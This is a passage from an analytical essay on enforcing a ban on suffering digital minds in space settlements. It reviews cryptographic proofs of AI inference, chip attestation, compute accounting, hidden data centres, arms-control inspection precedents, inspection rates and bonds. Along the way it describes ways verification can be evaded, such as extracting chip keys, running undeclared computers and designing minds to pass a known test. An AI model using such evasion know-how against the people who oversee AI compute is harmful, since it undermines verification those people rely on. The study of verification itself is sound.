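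Making Solberg's proof took 50 times as long as running the model in his own software, and about 90 times as long as running it in a faster standard engine. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one core of a server processor, while rerunning the model took less than 2 seconds on the graphics processor. The verifier saves no time on a computation this short, but it can use much weaker hardware and doesn't need a copy of the model.

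Solberg's proof is also about 140 megabytes long and is not zero-knowledge. He calculates that about 19,000 such proofs would reveal every parameter of the model, so if the model were a person, the inspector would then have a copy of that person.

The AI company Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system that does hide the model. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens a second on one high-end processor, for a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. But by default, each proof confirms only one token, the one that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens.

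Proofs of learning take more computation. Xia and colleagues put the computation needed to prove one fine-tuning step, a small update to a trained model, at about a thousand times that of the step itself. A mind that learns from experience may be closer to this case than to a model that only answers questions. But the computation needed may grow more slowly than the size of the mind. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving took only 8.3 times as long for a model with 104 times as many parameters, though that excludes the computation needed to commit to the model, which rose roughly in line with its size.

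The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure, and nobody has used one on anything like a human mind.

### The price in minds

Suppose a community wants to run as many happy minds as it can, and the ban on suffering limits it only by requiring proofs. If proving that a mind's computation kept the rule takes 50 times as much computing as running the mind, the community can run only one fifty-first as many minds as it could without the proofs, so its residual value is about 0.02. The table shows the value of conditional inclusion with the earlier model's other figures, a 10 per cent chance of grave acts and a 5 per cent escape rate.

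| Cost of proof, as a multiple of the computation | Residual value | Worth of conditional inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −30 |
| 50 | 0.02 | −28 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −21 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 61 |

Admission under the rule beats exclusion only if proving a computation takes less than about 2.3 times the resources of the computation itself. Proofs might also replace some of the other enforcement, which took 20 units of resources in the model. Even if they replaced all of it, the limit would rise only to 9 times. Proofs would barely affect cathedral builders, but at today's overhead they would use up almost all of a digital community's resources.

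Proving only a random sample takes much less computation. The community could commit to a record of everything its computers did, and the enforcer could then pick 1 per cent of the time intervals at random and demand full proofs for those. If a full proof takes 50 times as much computation as the original work, the sampled proofs would add about half as much computation as the original work, plus whatever the commitments require. If the community tormented minds in one interval in a thousand and the enforcer checked 10,000 intervals, the chance of missing every violation would be about 1 in 22,000. But a community that tormented minds during only one interval would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection.

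Researchers already use sampling within a single computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to a record of its work and then reveals the steps along a few random paths. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to make a full proof. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), a lighter check added about 1 per cent to the resources needed to run a model. With that overhead, a digital community would keep nearly all its residual value, but the evidence is weaker than a full proof.

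Sampling also finds torment only after it has happened. To prevent torment, the enforcer would have to approve each program before it ran, and use proofs to confirm that the community had not run a different one.

### Chips that vouch for their software

Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what software it is running, is much cheaper than a proof. It relies on digital signatures. The signer has a secret number, the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature without being able to forge one. In a typical design, attestation works as follows:

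1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints together with the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the fingerprints on a list of approved programs.

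These steps don't prove that the chip's reports are true. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that users have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages its keys. It also says that such systems usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that current versions are generally impractical for the largest AI models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, for example, someone who extracted the key from a chip that reports its own location could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

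People with physical access to commercial chips have extracted secrets that the chips were designed to protect. A distant community would have access to all its own hardware and could study it for centuries. That access would not help it forge a cryptographic proof, because the proof's security depends on mathematics and not on who holds the computer.

A resident enforcer could make the chips itself, seal them in cases that record any attempt to open them, and take responsibility for their keys. The community would then need assurance that the chips weren't being used to spy on it. Participants at the workshop suggested publishing the designs of such devices, so that people could check that the devices couldn't leak more information than intended.

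### Computers that nobody declared

The sect could run choirs on half its computers, prove that it had done so, and run its hell on the other half, because the proof covers only the computation that the sect declared.

Governments would face the same problem if they agreed to limit AI development and didn't trust one another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would have to check the declared work and show that no undeclared work had taken place. That means accounting for all activity in known data centres and finding any hidden ones.

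Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a method for checking the known data centres. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and then work out whether the remaining unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm how the owner used 7.1 million of them. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million, the remaining 100,000 are far too few. But if ten chips can run one suffering mind, 100,000 chip-hours could run it for 10,000 hours, which is more than a year.

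As a separate check, an enforcer could use power meters to compare the energy a settlement used with the energy its proven programs should have needed. But if a star like the Sun could support 10^20 human-scale lives, as estimated earlier, an error of one part in a billion would leave enough energy unaccounted for to run a hundred billion minds. The sect could also secretly develop more efficient computers and run extra minds on the energy it saved. Baker and colleagues say that predicting how much power a given program should draw is still an unsolved problem.

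At the AViD workshop, Baker outlined a proposal for another check, in which computers would answer challenges about what their memory holds or prove that they had erased it. For instance, an enforcer could fill a supposedly idle computer's memory with random data and ask questions that the computer could answer only if it still held all the data, which would leave little memory for running a mind.

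None of these checks helps with a computer the enforcer doesn't know about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls secret data centres the hardest challenge. He cites an estimate that about half the new techniques behind two leading AI models took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects using thousands of chips for several months. A ban on all suffering minds would have to catch much smaller projects, while Forethought's ban on astronomical suffering is closer to what Baker and colleagues think inspectors could check.

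Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. A resident enforcer in space would have a large advantage in doing this over inspectors on Earth, where chips have been leaving factories for decades. It would arrive before the first factory existed, so its inventory could start at zero. It would still have to watch every workshop able to make a computer, and an inventory of chips would miss a mind that the sect grew from living tissue.

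### What is ready

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks on compliance with international agreements. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

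The technical layers don't work well enough yet. Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around them until there is substantial progress, and say engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed need years of research. But they think that in less than two years engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on how people use chips among the methods that need significant research first.

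*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) does not claim that many of the tools it discusses are feasible. The workshop report is more optimistic, saying that although many approaches can't yet work at scale, better cryptographic proofs and more secure chips are making stronger assurance technically feasible.

Whistleblowing and interviews could start almost at once because they need no new technology, but they depend on someone being willing to talk. A government that breaks an AI agreement may employ thousands of people with doubts, while the sect's settlement may contain none.

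### Minds hidden from their hosts

Even the owner of a computer may not know whether it is running a mind. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, so the owner sees neither the data nor the result. Secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them has all the data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have applied both methods to language models, though with significant overhead.

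In principle, encrypted computation could hide a mind from the people whose computers run it. A harmless community that rents out spare computers might unknowingly run part of the sect's hell. The enforcer could search those computers and find only what looked like noise.

An assembly could forbid encrypted programs unless a zero-knowledge proof showed that they were on the approved register. Customers could keep their secrets, but they would have to pay for both the encryption and the proof. The assembly would also have to require the host to ask for the proof, because otherwise the host could profit from not knowing whether a program was approved.

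### Passing the wrong test

A proof can show that a program passed a stated test for suffering, but not that the test detects suffering. Baker and colleagues make the same point about AI agreements. Even if inspectors proved that a developer had used less computing than permitted, someone would still have to work out whether the limit made anyone safer.

If the test checks for a self-model and Metzinger is wrong that suffering requires one, every proof could be valid while the programs were suffering. The proofs might even delay the discovery of that suffering, because people would have less reason to look for it.

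The sect would have to know the test to prove that it had passed, so it could look for a design that exploited such a mistake. A zero-knowledge proof would show the enforcer only that the sect had passed, concealing details that might have made an inspector suspicious, such as a program that keeps simulating flames.

Proofs also apply only to a precisely defined version of a program. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so two runs may give slightly different answers. Solberg avoided this by rebuilding his model in whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. The rebuilt model's top-ranked token matched the original's only 86.3 per cent of the time, though rebuilt versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests.

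A digital woman who had to run in provable arithmetic might therefore make different choices. She might not care, just as people don't care about the random noise in their own neurons. But if she thought the rebuilt version was someone else, the rule would be a much greater burden to her than the extra computing power it required.

### Cryptography that has to last

Every practical proof system assumes that some problem is too hard to solve, such as finding two sets of data with the same fingerprint. Such assumptions sometimes fail within decades. The hash function MD5 came out in 1992, and researchers published two inputs with the same fingerprint in 2004. SHA-1 came out in 1995, and researchers published such a pair for it in 2017. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve methods behind many current proof systems. Xia and colleagues consider systems built on hash functions,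 such as Solberg's, plausibly safe from one.

A community with a star could also make far more guesses than any cheat on Earth. Assuming an ideal hash function, a cheat has about one chance in 10^31 of fooling Solberg's system on each attempt. The world's bitcoin miners make roughly 10^21 guesses of a similar kind every second, so they would need about 300 years to make 10^31 attempts. At the efficiency of today's miners, a settlement using 1 per cent of a Sun-like star's output could make as many in less than a thousandth of a second. It could find two inputs with the same 256-bit fingerprint, the usual length today, in under half an hour.

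Longer fingerprints would solve this problem. If they were twice as long, finding a match by guessing would take the star's whole output for about 10^32 years. The proofs would also need more checks to lower the chance of success on each attempt, and both changes would increase the computation they require.

Longer fingerprints don't help if somebody finds a flaw in the method itself, and the sect would have good reason to look for one and keep it secret. The enforcer could demand proofs from several unrelated systems, so the sect would have to break them all, but the community would pay for each proof. Mistakes in the software are also a danger. Solberg reports that Anthropic used a proof-checking program to confirm the mathematics behind FlashProve, but only tested the code that runs it.

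Distance makes a broken proof system harder to replace. A proof from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to reach Earth. If people on Earth discovered a flaw in the system, they could no longer rely on the proofs already on their way, and they would have to wait at least 5 million years for improved ones. A resident enforcer could switch to a new system much sooner, if it learned of the flaw before the sect did.

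A cryptographic flaw discovered later doesn't make an earlier honest proof false, but it can expose old secrets. Some zero-knowledge proofs protect their secrets even against unlimited computing power, but most encrypted records don't. An outsider could copy a community's encrypted records today and read them a thousand years later if someone had broken the encryption by then.

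## Inspection and privacy inside a community's own simulations

Even a flawless proof shows only that a program passed a test. An enforcer might have to look inside a simulation to learn how the minds there are faring, and the people who live there might have good reasons to keep the enforcer out.

A simulation can hide a crime better than any building can. A man who tortures someone in his cellar risks a neighbour hearing, the victim escaping or the police finding a body. A simulated victim has no neighbours to hear her and no way to escape, and her maker can mute her, erase her memory of the torture or delete her without leaving a trace. There may also be a billion others like her. No decent legal system would let a householder turn the police away from a cellar where they had good reason to suspect torture, and the owner of a computer should have no stronger right to refuse inspection.

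But for a woman who lives as software, the computer is her body and brain as well as her home. An inspector who reads the computer's memory can read thoughts she has never told anyone, and one who copies it has a copy of her. International human rights law lets governments restrict religious practice for reasons such as public safety, but it allows no restriction on freedom of thought.

An inspection can do harm even when it finds nothing. In 63 BCE the Roman general Pompey walked into the innermost room of the Temple in Jerusalem, which only the high priest could enter, and only on one day a year. The historian Tacitus wrote that the room was empty, but Jews remembered the visit as a desecration.

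If a powerful digital mind imagines a person in enough detail, the imagined person might be conscious, and could then be harmed within the mind's own private thoughts. Nick Bostrom discussed this danger in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "mind crime". Conduct rules are supposed to forbid only acts and leave beliefs alone, but here imagining the person would itself be the forbidden act, and an enforcer could prevent it only by policing what the mind imagines.

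### Inspectors in Antarctica, on the Moon and in chemical plants

Governments have already agreed to let outsiders inspect some sensitive places. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) gives observers from the main member countries "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent, including all stations and equipment. Observers answer only to the courts of their own country, so a host country can't stop a visit by arresting them.

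Countries have used this right, but unevenly. Over about ten years, inspectors from 15 countries visited more than 50 stations, according to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*. Australia has inspected 12 times since 1963. Its team reached Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2020, 37 years after its previous ground inspection, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. The team's report, *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*, says staff at every station visited that season gave the team full access and answered all its questions. The United States did no inspections between 2012 and 2020, according to HSToday. Inspections require expensive ships and aircraft, and a team member who speaks the station's language. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on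 Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) discusses a list of stations that nobody had inspected since the continent's environmental rules took effect.

Inspectors have found it harder to get anyone to act on what they see. When nine countries led by Britain suggested improvements based on a decade of visits, some governments objected to reporting back on what they had fixed, saying this would infringe their sovereignty. According to *Failing to learn from inspections*, the governments at the meeting agreed on little except a searchable archive of reports.

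Antarctica is also an easy case, because the stations are workplaces with no permanent residents. The Outer Space Treaty's right of inspection is more limited, and no government has yet tested it. Article XII requires notice and grants access only "on a basis of reciprocity". It applies only to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it would not cover a bank of computers orbiting a star.

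The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does the most to protect secrets. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of the council's members vote to within 12 hours. The host then has a right to managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

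A community with a sacred place could keep an inspector out of the inner room if it could show by other means, such as power readings, that nothing in the room was running a mind. If the community refused to offer any evidence, the enforcer could treat the refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume the worst when a country won't cooperate.

The convention's timetable would not work for software. A host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Chemicals leave traces in pipes and soil that are hard to remove in four and a half days, but a community could delete a mind in seconds. An enforcer would need to secure the computers' records before negotiating access.

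Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits under the convention. But in its first quarter-century no government asked for a challenge inspection, even though governments publicly accused one another of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Communities that had to accuse a neighbour before anyone could look inside its simulations might hesitate for the same reasons. Routine or random inspections avoid this problem because nobody has to make an accusation.

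### Learning only the verdict

A bomb-sniffing dog can tell a guard that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency, a system that enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. Forethought cites this work as a sketch of how people might limit a resident enforcer to its code.

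Ordinary inspections usually reveal too much because facts come bundled together. A customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. Anyone who sees the information can copy it, and a trusted overseer is one more party who could misuse it. Even power meters, which seem a mild way to check for undeclared computing, can be intrusive. Trask and colleagues point out that detailed electricity readings can reveal which television channel a household is watching.

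They divide the solution into five parts. In an inspection for suffering, these might work as follows:

- **Input privacy:** A test program examines the minds in encrypted form, so nobody who runs the test can read them.
- **Output privacy:** The result contains so little that nobody can work backwards from it to private facts.
- **Input verification:** The enforcer gets evidence that the data came from the minds actually running, and not from a happy choir that the community keeps for visitors.
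- **Output verification:** The enforcer gets evidence that the agreed test ran correctly.
- **Flow governance:** Several parties hold keys, and nobody can change the test unless they all agree.

Control over the test matters most, because an enforcer who chooses the questions can learn a great deal even from one-word answers. It could ask "Is anyone in this simulation in agony?", but it could also ask "Does anyone here doubt the official religion?" Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one person from a million, so a community that let the enforcer write the questions would have hardly any privacy left.

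Trask and colleagues accept that technology can't ensure that people ask good questions. They describe a company that analyses people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and still uses what it learns to manipulate them. A majority could search for heretics in the same way. Trask and colleagues also think that nobody can ever fully solve the copying problem. This problem is much more serious for a person's mind than for a medical record, because someone who obtained a leaked copy of the mind could torture it.

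### The warhead behind the curtain

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before a country dismantles it and claims the credit, but the country can't let them learn how the warhead works. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston use marbles to explain their solution.

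Alice has two bags with 37 marbles in each. She wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a secret number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, which already hold, say, 500 marbles apiece. Bob counts 537 in both, so he knows that the bags match, but he can't tell how many marbles came from a bag. If Alice had prepared one mismatched pair, Bob would have had a nine-in-ten chance of finding it.

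With warheads, the inspector uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons fired through a warhead would normally produce a pattern that reveals the design. In a later version of the method, the owner therefore preloads each detector with the opposite pattern, like a photographic negative. A genuine warhead brings every part of the detector to the same total, so the inspector sees no pattern. The secret pattern is never recorded during the inspection, so the inspector can't steal it.

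The inspector also decides at the last moment which detector goes with which warhead, including a reference warhead that everyone accepts as real. Suppose the owner brings nine fakes and the real reference, each with a negative made to match it. The deception is sure to succeed only if the inspector happens to give the real warhead its own negative, a one-in-ten chance. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate that if a mismatch goes undetected a tenth of the time, the owner has a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection. A second round would cut that to about 4 per cent.

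A test of the method used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. When the hidden arrangement matched the reference, the detectors showed only random noise. The test clearly detected three altered arrangements. A fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect, because a genuine item would give a result that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time.

Letting an inspector choose at the last minute what to check would work well for simulations, because a community would have to prepare every mind as if the enforcer might check it. If a community runs a million copies of one approved design, the enforcer could also compare them with a reference and confirm that they all match without reading any of them. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the fuller account by the same three scientists, suggests that similar methods could compare personal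 data without anyone measuring it.

But the reference itself must be authenticated. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that otherwise every item could pass because they are all identical empty containers. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Inspectors might get a good one by choosing it from a missile on active duty, but there is no comparable place to find a digital mind that everybody knows is happy.

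A failed test is also dangerous because it reveals part of the secret pattern, whether the warhead differs from the reference or is only lined up badly. Owners can reduce this risk by making their warheads all alike. But a digital person changes as she learns from experience, so she would fail to match her approved original within days, and the mismatch could expose the experiences that had changed her.

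The alternative is to check for agreed properties. For example, a warhead must contain a minimum mass of plutonium, or a mind must have no state that works like severe pain. This allows for individual differences, but Glaser and colleagues warn that a warhead's owner who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which ways of cheating will pass.

### How often to inspect

An enforcer that inspects at random can leave most people alone most of the time. How often it must inspect depends on what a community could gain by cheating.

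Suppose that breaking the rule brings a community a gain of g if nobody notices and a loss of F if somebody does. Obeying brings neither. If an inspection happens with probability i and always finds the violation, breaking the rule is worth on average

(1 − i)g − iF

This is below zero when i(g + F) is greater than g, so the community does better by obeying if

i > g/(g + F)

The historians described earlier keep nine-tenths of what they want under the rule. A share worth 100 to them without the rule is worth 90 with it, so g is 10. If cheats lose their whole share, the historians would lose the 90 they could have had by complying, so F is 90. Any chance of inspection above 10 per cent deters them. The sect that wants to punish sinners keeps only a tenth, so its g is 90, its F is 10, and deterring it takes a chance of inspection above 90 per cent.

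When the penalty is loss of the share, the threshold is always 1 − r, where r is residual value. If each inspection misses some violations, inspectors have to come more often.

| Residual value (r) | Chance of inspection needed if none miss | Chance needed if one in five miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | No chance is high enough |

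Random inspection therefore works well for deterring communities that would lose little by obeying, but poorly for deterring the sect. An assembly could inspect communities at different rates, but basing those rates on what people value would bring back a mild form of value screening. A single rate high enough to deter the sect would subject the historians to nine times as many inspections as are needed to deter them.

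Enforcers can also be tempted to stop inspecting. Suppose an inspection uses 1 unit of the enforcer's resources and catching a violation is worth 50 units to it. If the chance of a violation is below 2 per cent, the enforcer saves resources by not inspecting, but the community then has a reason to cheat. In the only stable outcome, the community cheats 2 per cent of the time, whatever the size of F. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989 that harsher penalties in a game like this lead the police to patrol less and leave the crime rate unchanged. An enforcer can avoid this problem by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it even when it expects to find nothing.

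Forethought also suggests that its code might set different levels of checking for different rules, so that a few people could get away with avoiding taxes but nobody could get away with an experiment that might destroy the universe.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Inspectors also need to know how much to trust a bad result. Suppose there are a million sites, of which 100 torment minds, and a test catches 99 per cent of violators but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will correctly flag 99 sites, along with 9,999 innocent ones, so a flagged site has less than a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. If the assembly took away the share of every community that failed, it would ruin about a hundred innocent communities for each guilty one.

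Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. A second test of the same quality would leave 98 violators and about 100 innocent sites flagged. A third would leave 97 violators and one innocent site flagged, so three of the original hundred violators would be missed. An assembly could have the early tests reveal only a verdict and let inspectors look inside a site only after it had failed three times. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would protect communities further.

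Errors in judging minds would probably be correlated. If all three tests rely on a theory that mistakes a vivid dream of pain for real pain, the same innocent dreamers will fail all three.

The figure of 1 per cent is also optimistic because the error rate of a test for suffering would be hard to measure. Doctors can measure how often a cancer test is wrong by waiting to see who develops cancer, but engineers would need many digital minds whose feelings they already knew. Humans who had moved into software could be some of these minds, but a test that was accurate on them might be less accurate on minds with unfamiliar designs.

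### Complaining and leaving

The inhabitants of a simulation could provide better evidence than any scan, and asking them intrudes less than reading their thoughts. The enforcer could give every mind a private channel for complaints that its maker can't block or read. Baker and colleagues similarly propose confidential whistleblower programmes for people who work on AI, which would cover only violations of the agreement so that other secrets stay safe.

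Prison inspections provide a precedent. Under a 2002 addition to the UN Convention against Torture, a UN subcommittee can visit places of detention in countries that have joined and interview prisoners without guards present. Prisoners may still be afraid to talk. The subcommittee suspended a visit to Rwanda in 2017, partly because it feared reprisals against people it had interviewed. The maker of a simulation could do something a prison governor can't, which is read a witness's memory of the interview after the inspector had left. An enforcer might have to keep checking on anyone who complained, or move them elsewhere.

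The philosopher Chandran Kukathas treats the freedom to leave as the main protection for members of every group. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that groups may run their own affairs, however illiberally, as long as nobody forces members to stay. He accepts that some groups will treat people badly, including children, because he thinks a state powerful enough to correct them could do more damage. In a 1992 essay, he had argued that the freedom to leave means little without a wider society willing to take people in.

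Okin objected that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. Her objection applies even to adults whom nobody physically stops. A woman who leaves may lose her family and everything familiar, so leaving can seem unthinkable. Okin also argued that members who can't credibly threaten to leave have less influence over how the group treats them.

Digital minds would face further obstacles to leaving. Somebody would have to send their data elsewhere and provide hardware to run it. If the 10^18 sinners in the sect's hell all asked for refuge, running them in comfort would take about 1 per cent of a star's output, as much as the hell itself uses. Sending a mind also normally means copying it. A refugee could arrive safely while the original stayed behind in torment, and her maker could claim to have deleted it. Her freedom to leave would protect her only if the enforcer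 could also make sure that no copy remained.

### Minds built not to complain

All these safeguards depend on minds that want to use them. The groups Kukathas describes can raise children to accept a hard life, but human beings sometimes rebel anyway. A maker of digital minds could remove a mind's wish to leave before first running it, or let it suffer while taking away its ability to say so.

Silence is evidence of contentment only if an unhappy mind would probably complain. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the minds in a simulation are suffering. If suffering minds would complain 95 per cent of the time and happy ones 1 per cent of the time, hearing no complaints lowers the chance of suffering to about 0.6 per cent. If the maker has built the minds so that they never complain when they suffer, hearing no complaints leaves it at about 10 per cent. An enforcer that took silence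 as reassurance would therefore reward makers who torment minds and prevent them from complaining.

Complaints can mislead too. The sect's enemies might smuggle in programs that plead convincingly for rescue but feel nothing, hoping the enforcer would seize the sect's share. A game with realistic villains and victims could cause the same false alarm by accident.

An enforcer could investigate how a mind came to be content or silent. If records showed that the maker had built minds that complained, then altered them until they stopped but left the cause of the complaints in place, that would be strong evidence of suffering. To collect it, the enforcer would have to inspect the community's workshops and design history, which might intrude less on the inhabitants than reading their minds. But a maker could evade this inspection by buying a silent design from someone else or searching for one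 on hidden computers.

An assembly could also forbid anyone to create minds that are unable to object. But a mind can object to its life only if it can find something wrong with it, and a community might have designed its people never to be dissatisfied so that they couldn't suffer. Requiring the community to give them the capacity for discontent could expose them to the suffering the rule is meant to prevent. If the assembly exempted designs that can't suffer, the sect would claim the exemption for its silent sinners, and the enforcer would have to examine the design without help from the minds inside.

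## Bonds and grants paid in stages

An enforcer that misses half of all violations can still deter them if the community has enough to lose. A bond is an asset that a community hands over at the start and loses if it is caught breaking the rule. In a staged grant, the assembly holds back most of the community's share and releases each part only if the community has complied so far.

### How large a bond has to be

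Suppose that breaking the rule brings a community a single, immediate gain, g. Somebody detects the violation with probability p, and the community then loses its bond, B, after a response lag of L years. Most people care less about losses that are far away. If a loss next year matters δ times as much to the community as a loss today, a loss in L years matters δ^L times as much. The community does better by obeying if pδ^L B is at least g, so

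B ≥ g/(pδ^L)

The earlier calculation for random inspections gave a lower threshold because it treated a cheat who got caught as losing the gain too. Here the community keeps the gain, since the crime is over before anyone can act. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.99, the bond has to be at least this large:

| Response lag | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 2g |
| 10 years | 2.2g |
| 100 years | 5.5g |
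| 1,000 years | 46,000g |
| 7.5 million years (Andromeda) | g times a number with more than 32,000 digits |

A bond that earns interest can be smaller. If it grows by 1 per cent a year and the community would forfeit the growth too, the growth nearly cancels the discounting, and a bond of 2.2g is enough even for a lag of 1,000 years. But nothing physical can grow at that rate for long. Within about 19,000 years, a bond that began as a single atom would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

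Some communities might not discount the future. Many utilitarians, for example, think it is a mistake to care less about something just because it happens later. For them, a long lag matters only because the crime can continue until somebody stops it. If the community gains g every year for L years, the bond must be at least gL/p. If p is 0.5, a settlement at Proxima would have to post about 25 years' worth of gains, and one in Andromeda about 15 million years' worth.

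That formula is correct only if the crime ends after L years whether or not anyone detects it. If an undetected crime could run for N years, the bond must be at least gL + gN(1 − p)/p. If a sect at Proxima had an even chance of running its hell undetected for a billion years, its bond would have to be worth slightly more than what the sect would gain from running the hell for that long.

Wrongful convictions also make a bond a weaker deterrent, because a community can lose its bond even if it obeys the rules. If honest communities lose their bonds with probability f, p − f replaces p in the first formula. A bond of any size therefore deters no one when the court is as likely to convict the innocent as the guilty.

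### Communities with too little to lose

Nobody can forfeit more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on safety.

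Communities that don't care about digital minds could be careless in the same way. In the earlier model, a share was worth 100 and grave acts would do harm worth 2,000. A community with only its share to lose would take precautions as if the harm were 100. Shavell found the problem less severe when the law punishes only carelessness, because people who take proper care are then not liable. An assembly could copy this by returning the whole bond to any community that ran only licensed programs, even if one of those programs turned out to suffer.

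A smaller bond can deter a deliberate crime, because it has to outweigh only the criminal's gain, which may be much less than the harm to the victims. The historians would gain 10 by breaking the rule. With a ten-year lag, a bond of about 22 deters them, and they can post it because their share under the rule is worth 90 to them. The sect would gain 90, so it would need a bond of about 199, which it could not post because its share under the rule is worth only 10 to it.

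If a community can lose only its share, forfeiture after ten years deters it only when its residual value is above about 0.69. A lag of 1,000 years raises that threshold to 0.99998.

Better detection would help with only some of these communities. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate wrongdoers who can't pay from wrongdoers who escape detection, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. A rich community that hides its crimes well can post a larger bond. The sect would have too little to lose even if an enforcer caught it every time and punished it at once.

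Governments sometimes respond by barring people who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. Companies that transport hazardous waste, for example, may have to own a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before operating. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that a minimum keeps out the people with the least reason to be careful, but also some poor people whose activities would do more good than harm. In his model, the best minimum is therefore always lower than the harm a person could cause. An assembly that demanded enormous bonds would likewise turn away harmless communities too poor to post them.

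A poor community could ask others to insure it. In one of Shavell's examples, a man who owns $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays $5,000 in advance, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm he can expect to do. The insurance makes him more careful if the insurer can see his precautions and charge him less for them. Otherwise it tends to make him less careful, and an insurer several light-years away would see very little of a community's precautions.

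A community that values the forbidden act above everything would sacrifice any bond to commit it. It might treat the bond as the price of a permit. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

Forfeiture also punishes innocent people. The sect's galaxy might contain children, converts, and billions of peaceful digital minds who would die if they lost the energy that runs them. The sect's victims would depend on the same energy. An assembly could accept as bonds only things that nobody needs to live. It could also divide the bond among the members and let anyone who reported a violation keep their share.

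### Ethereum's deposits

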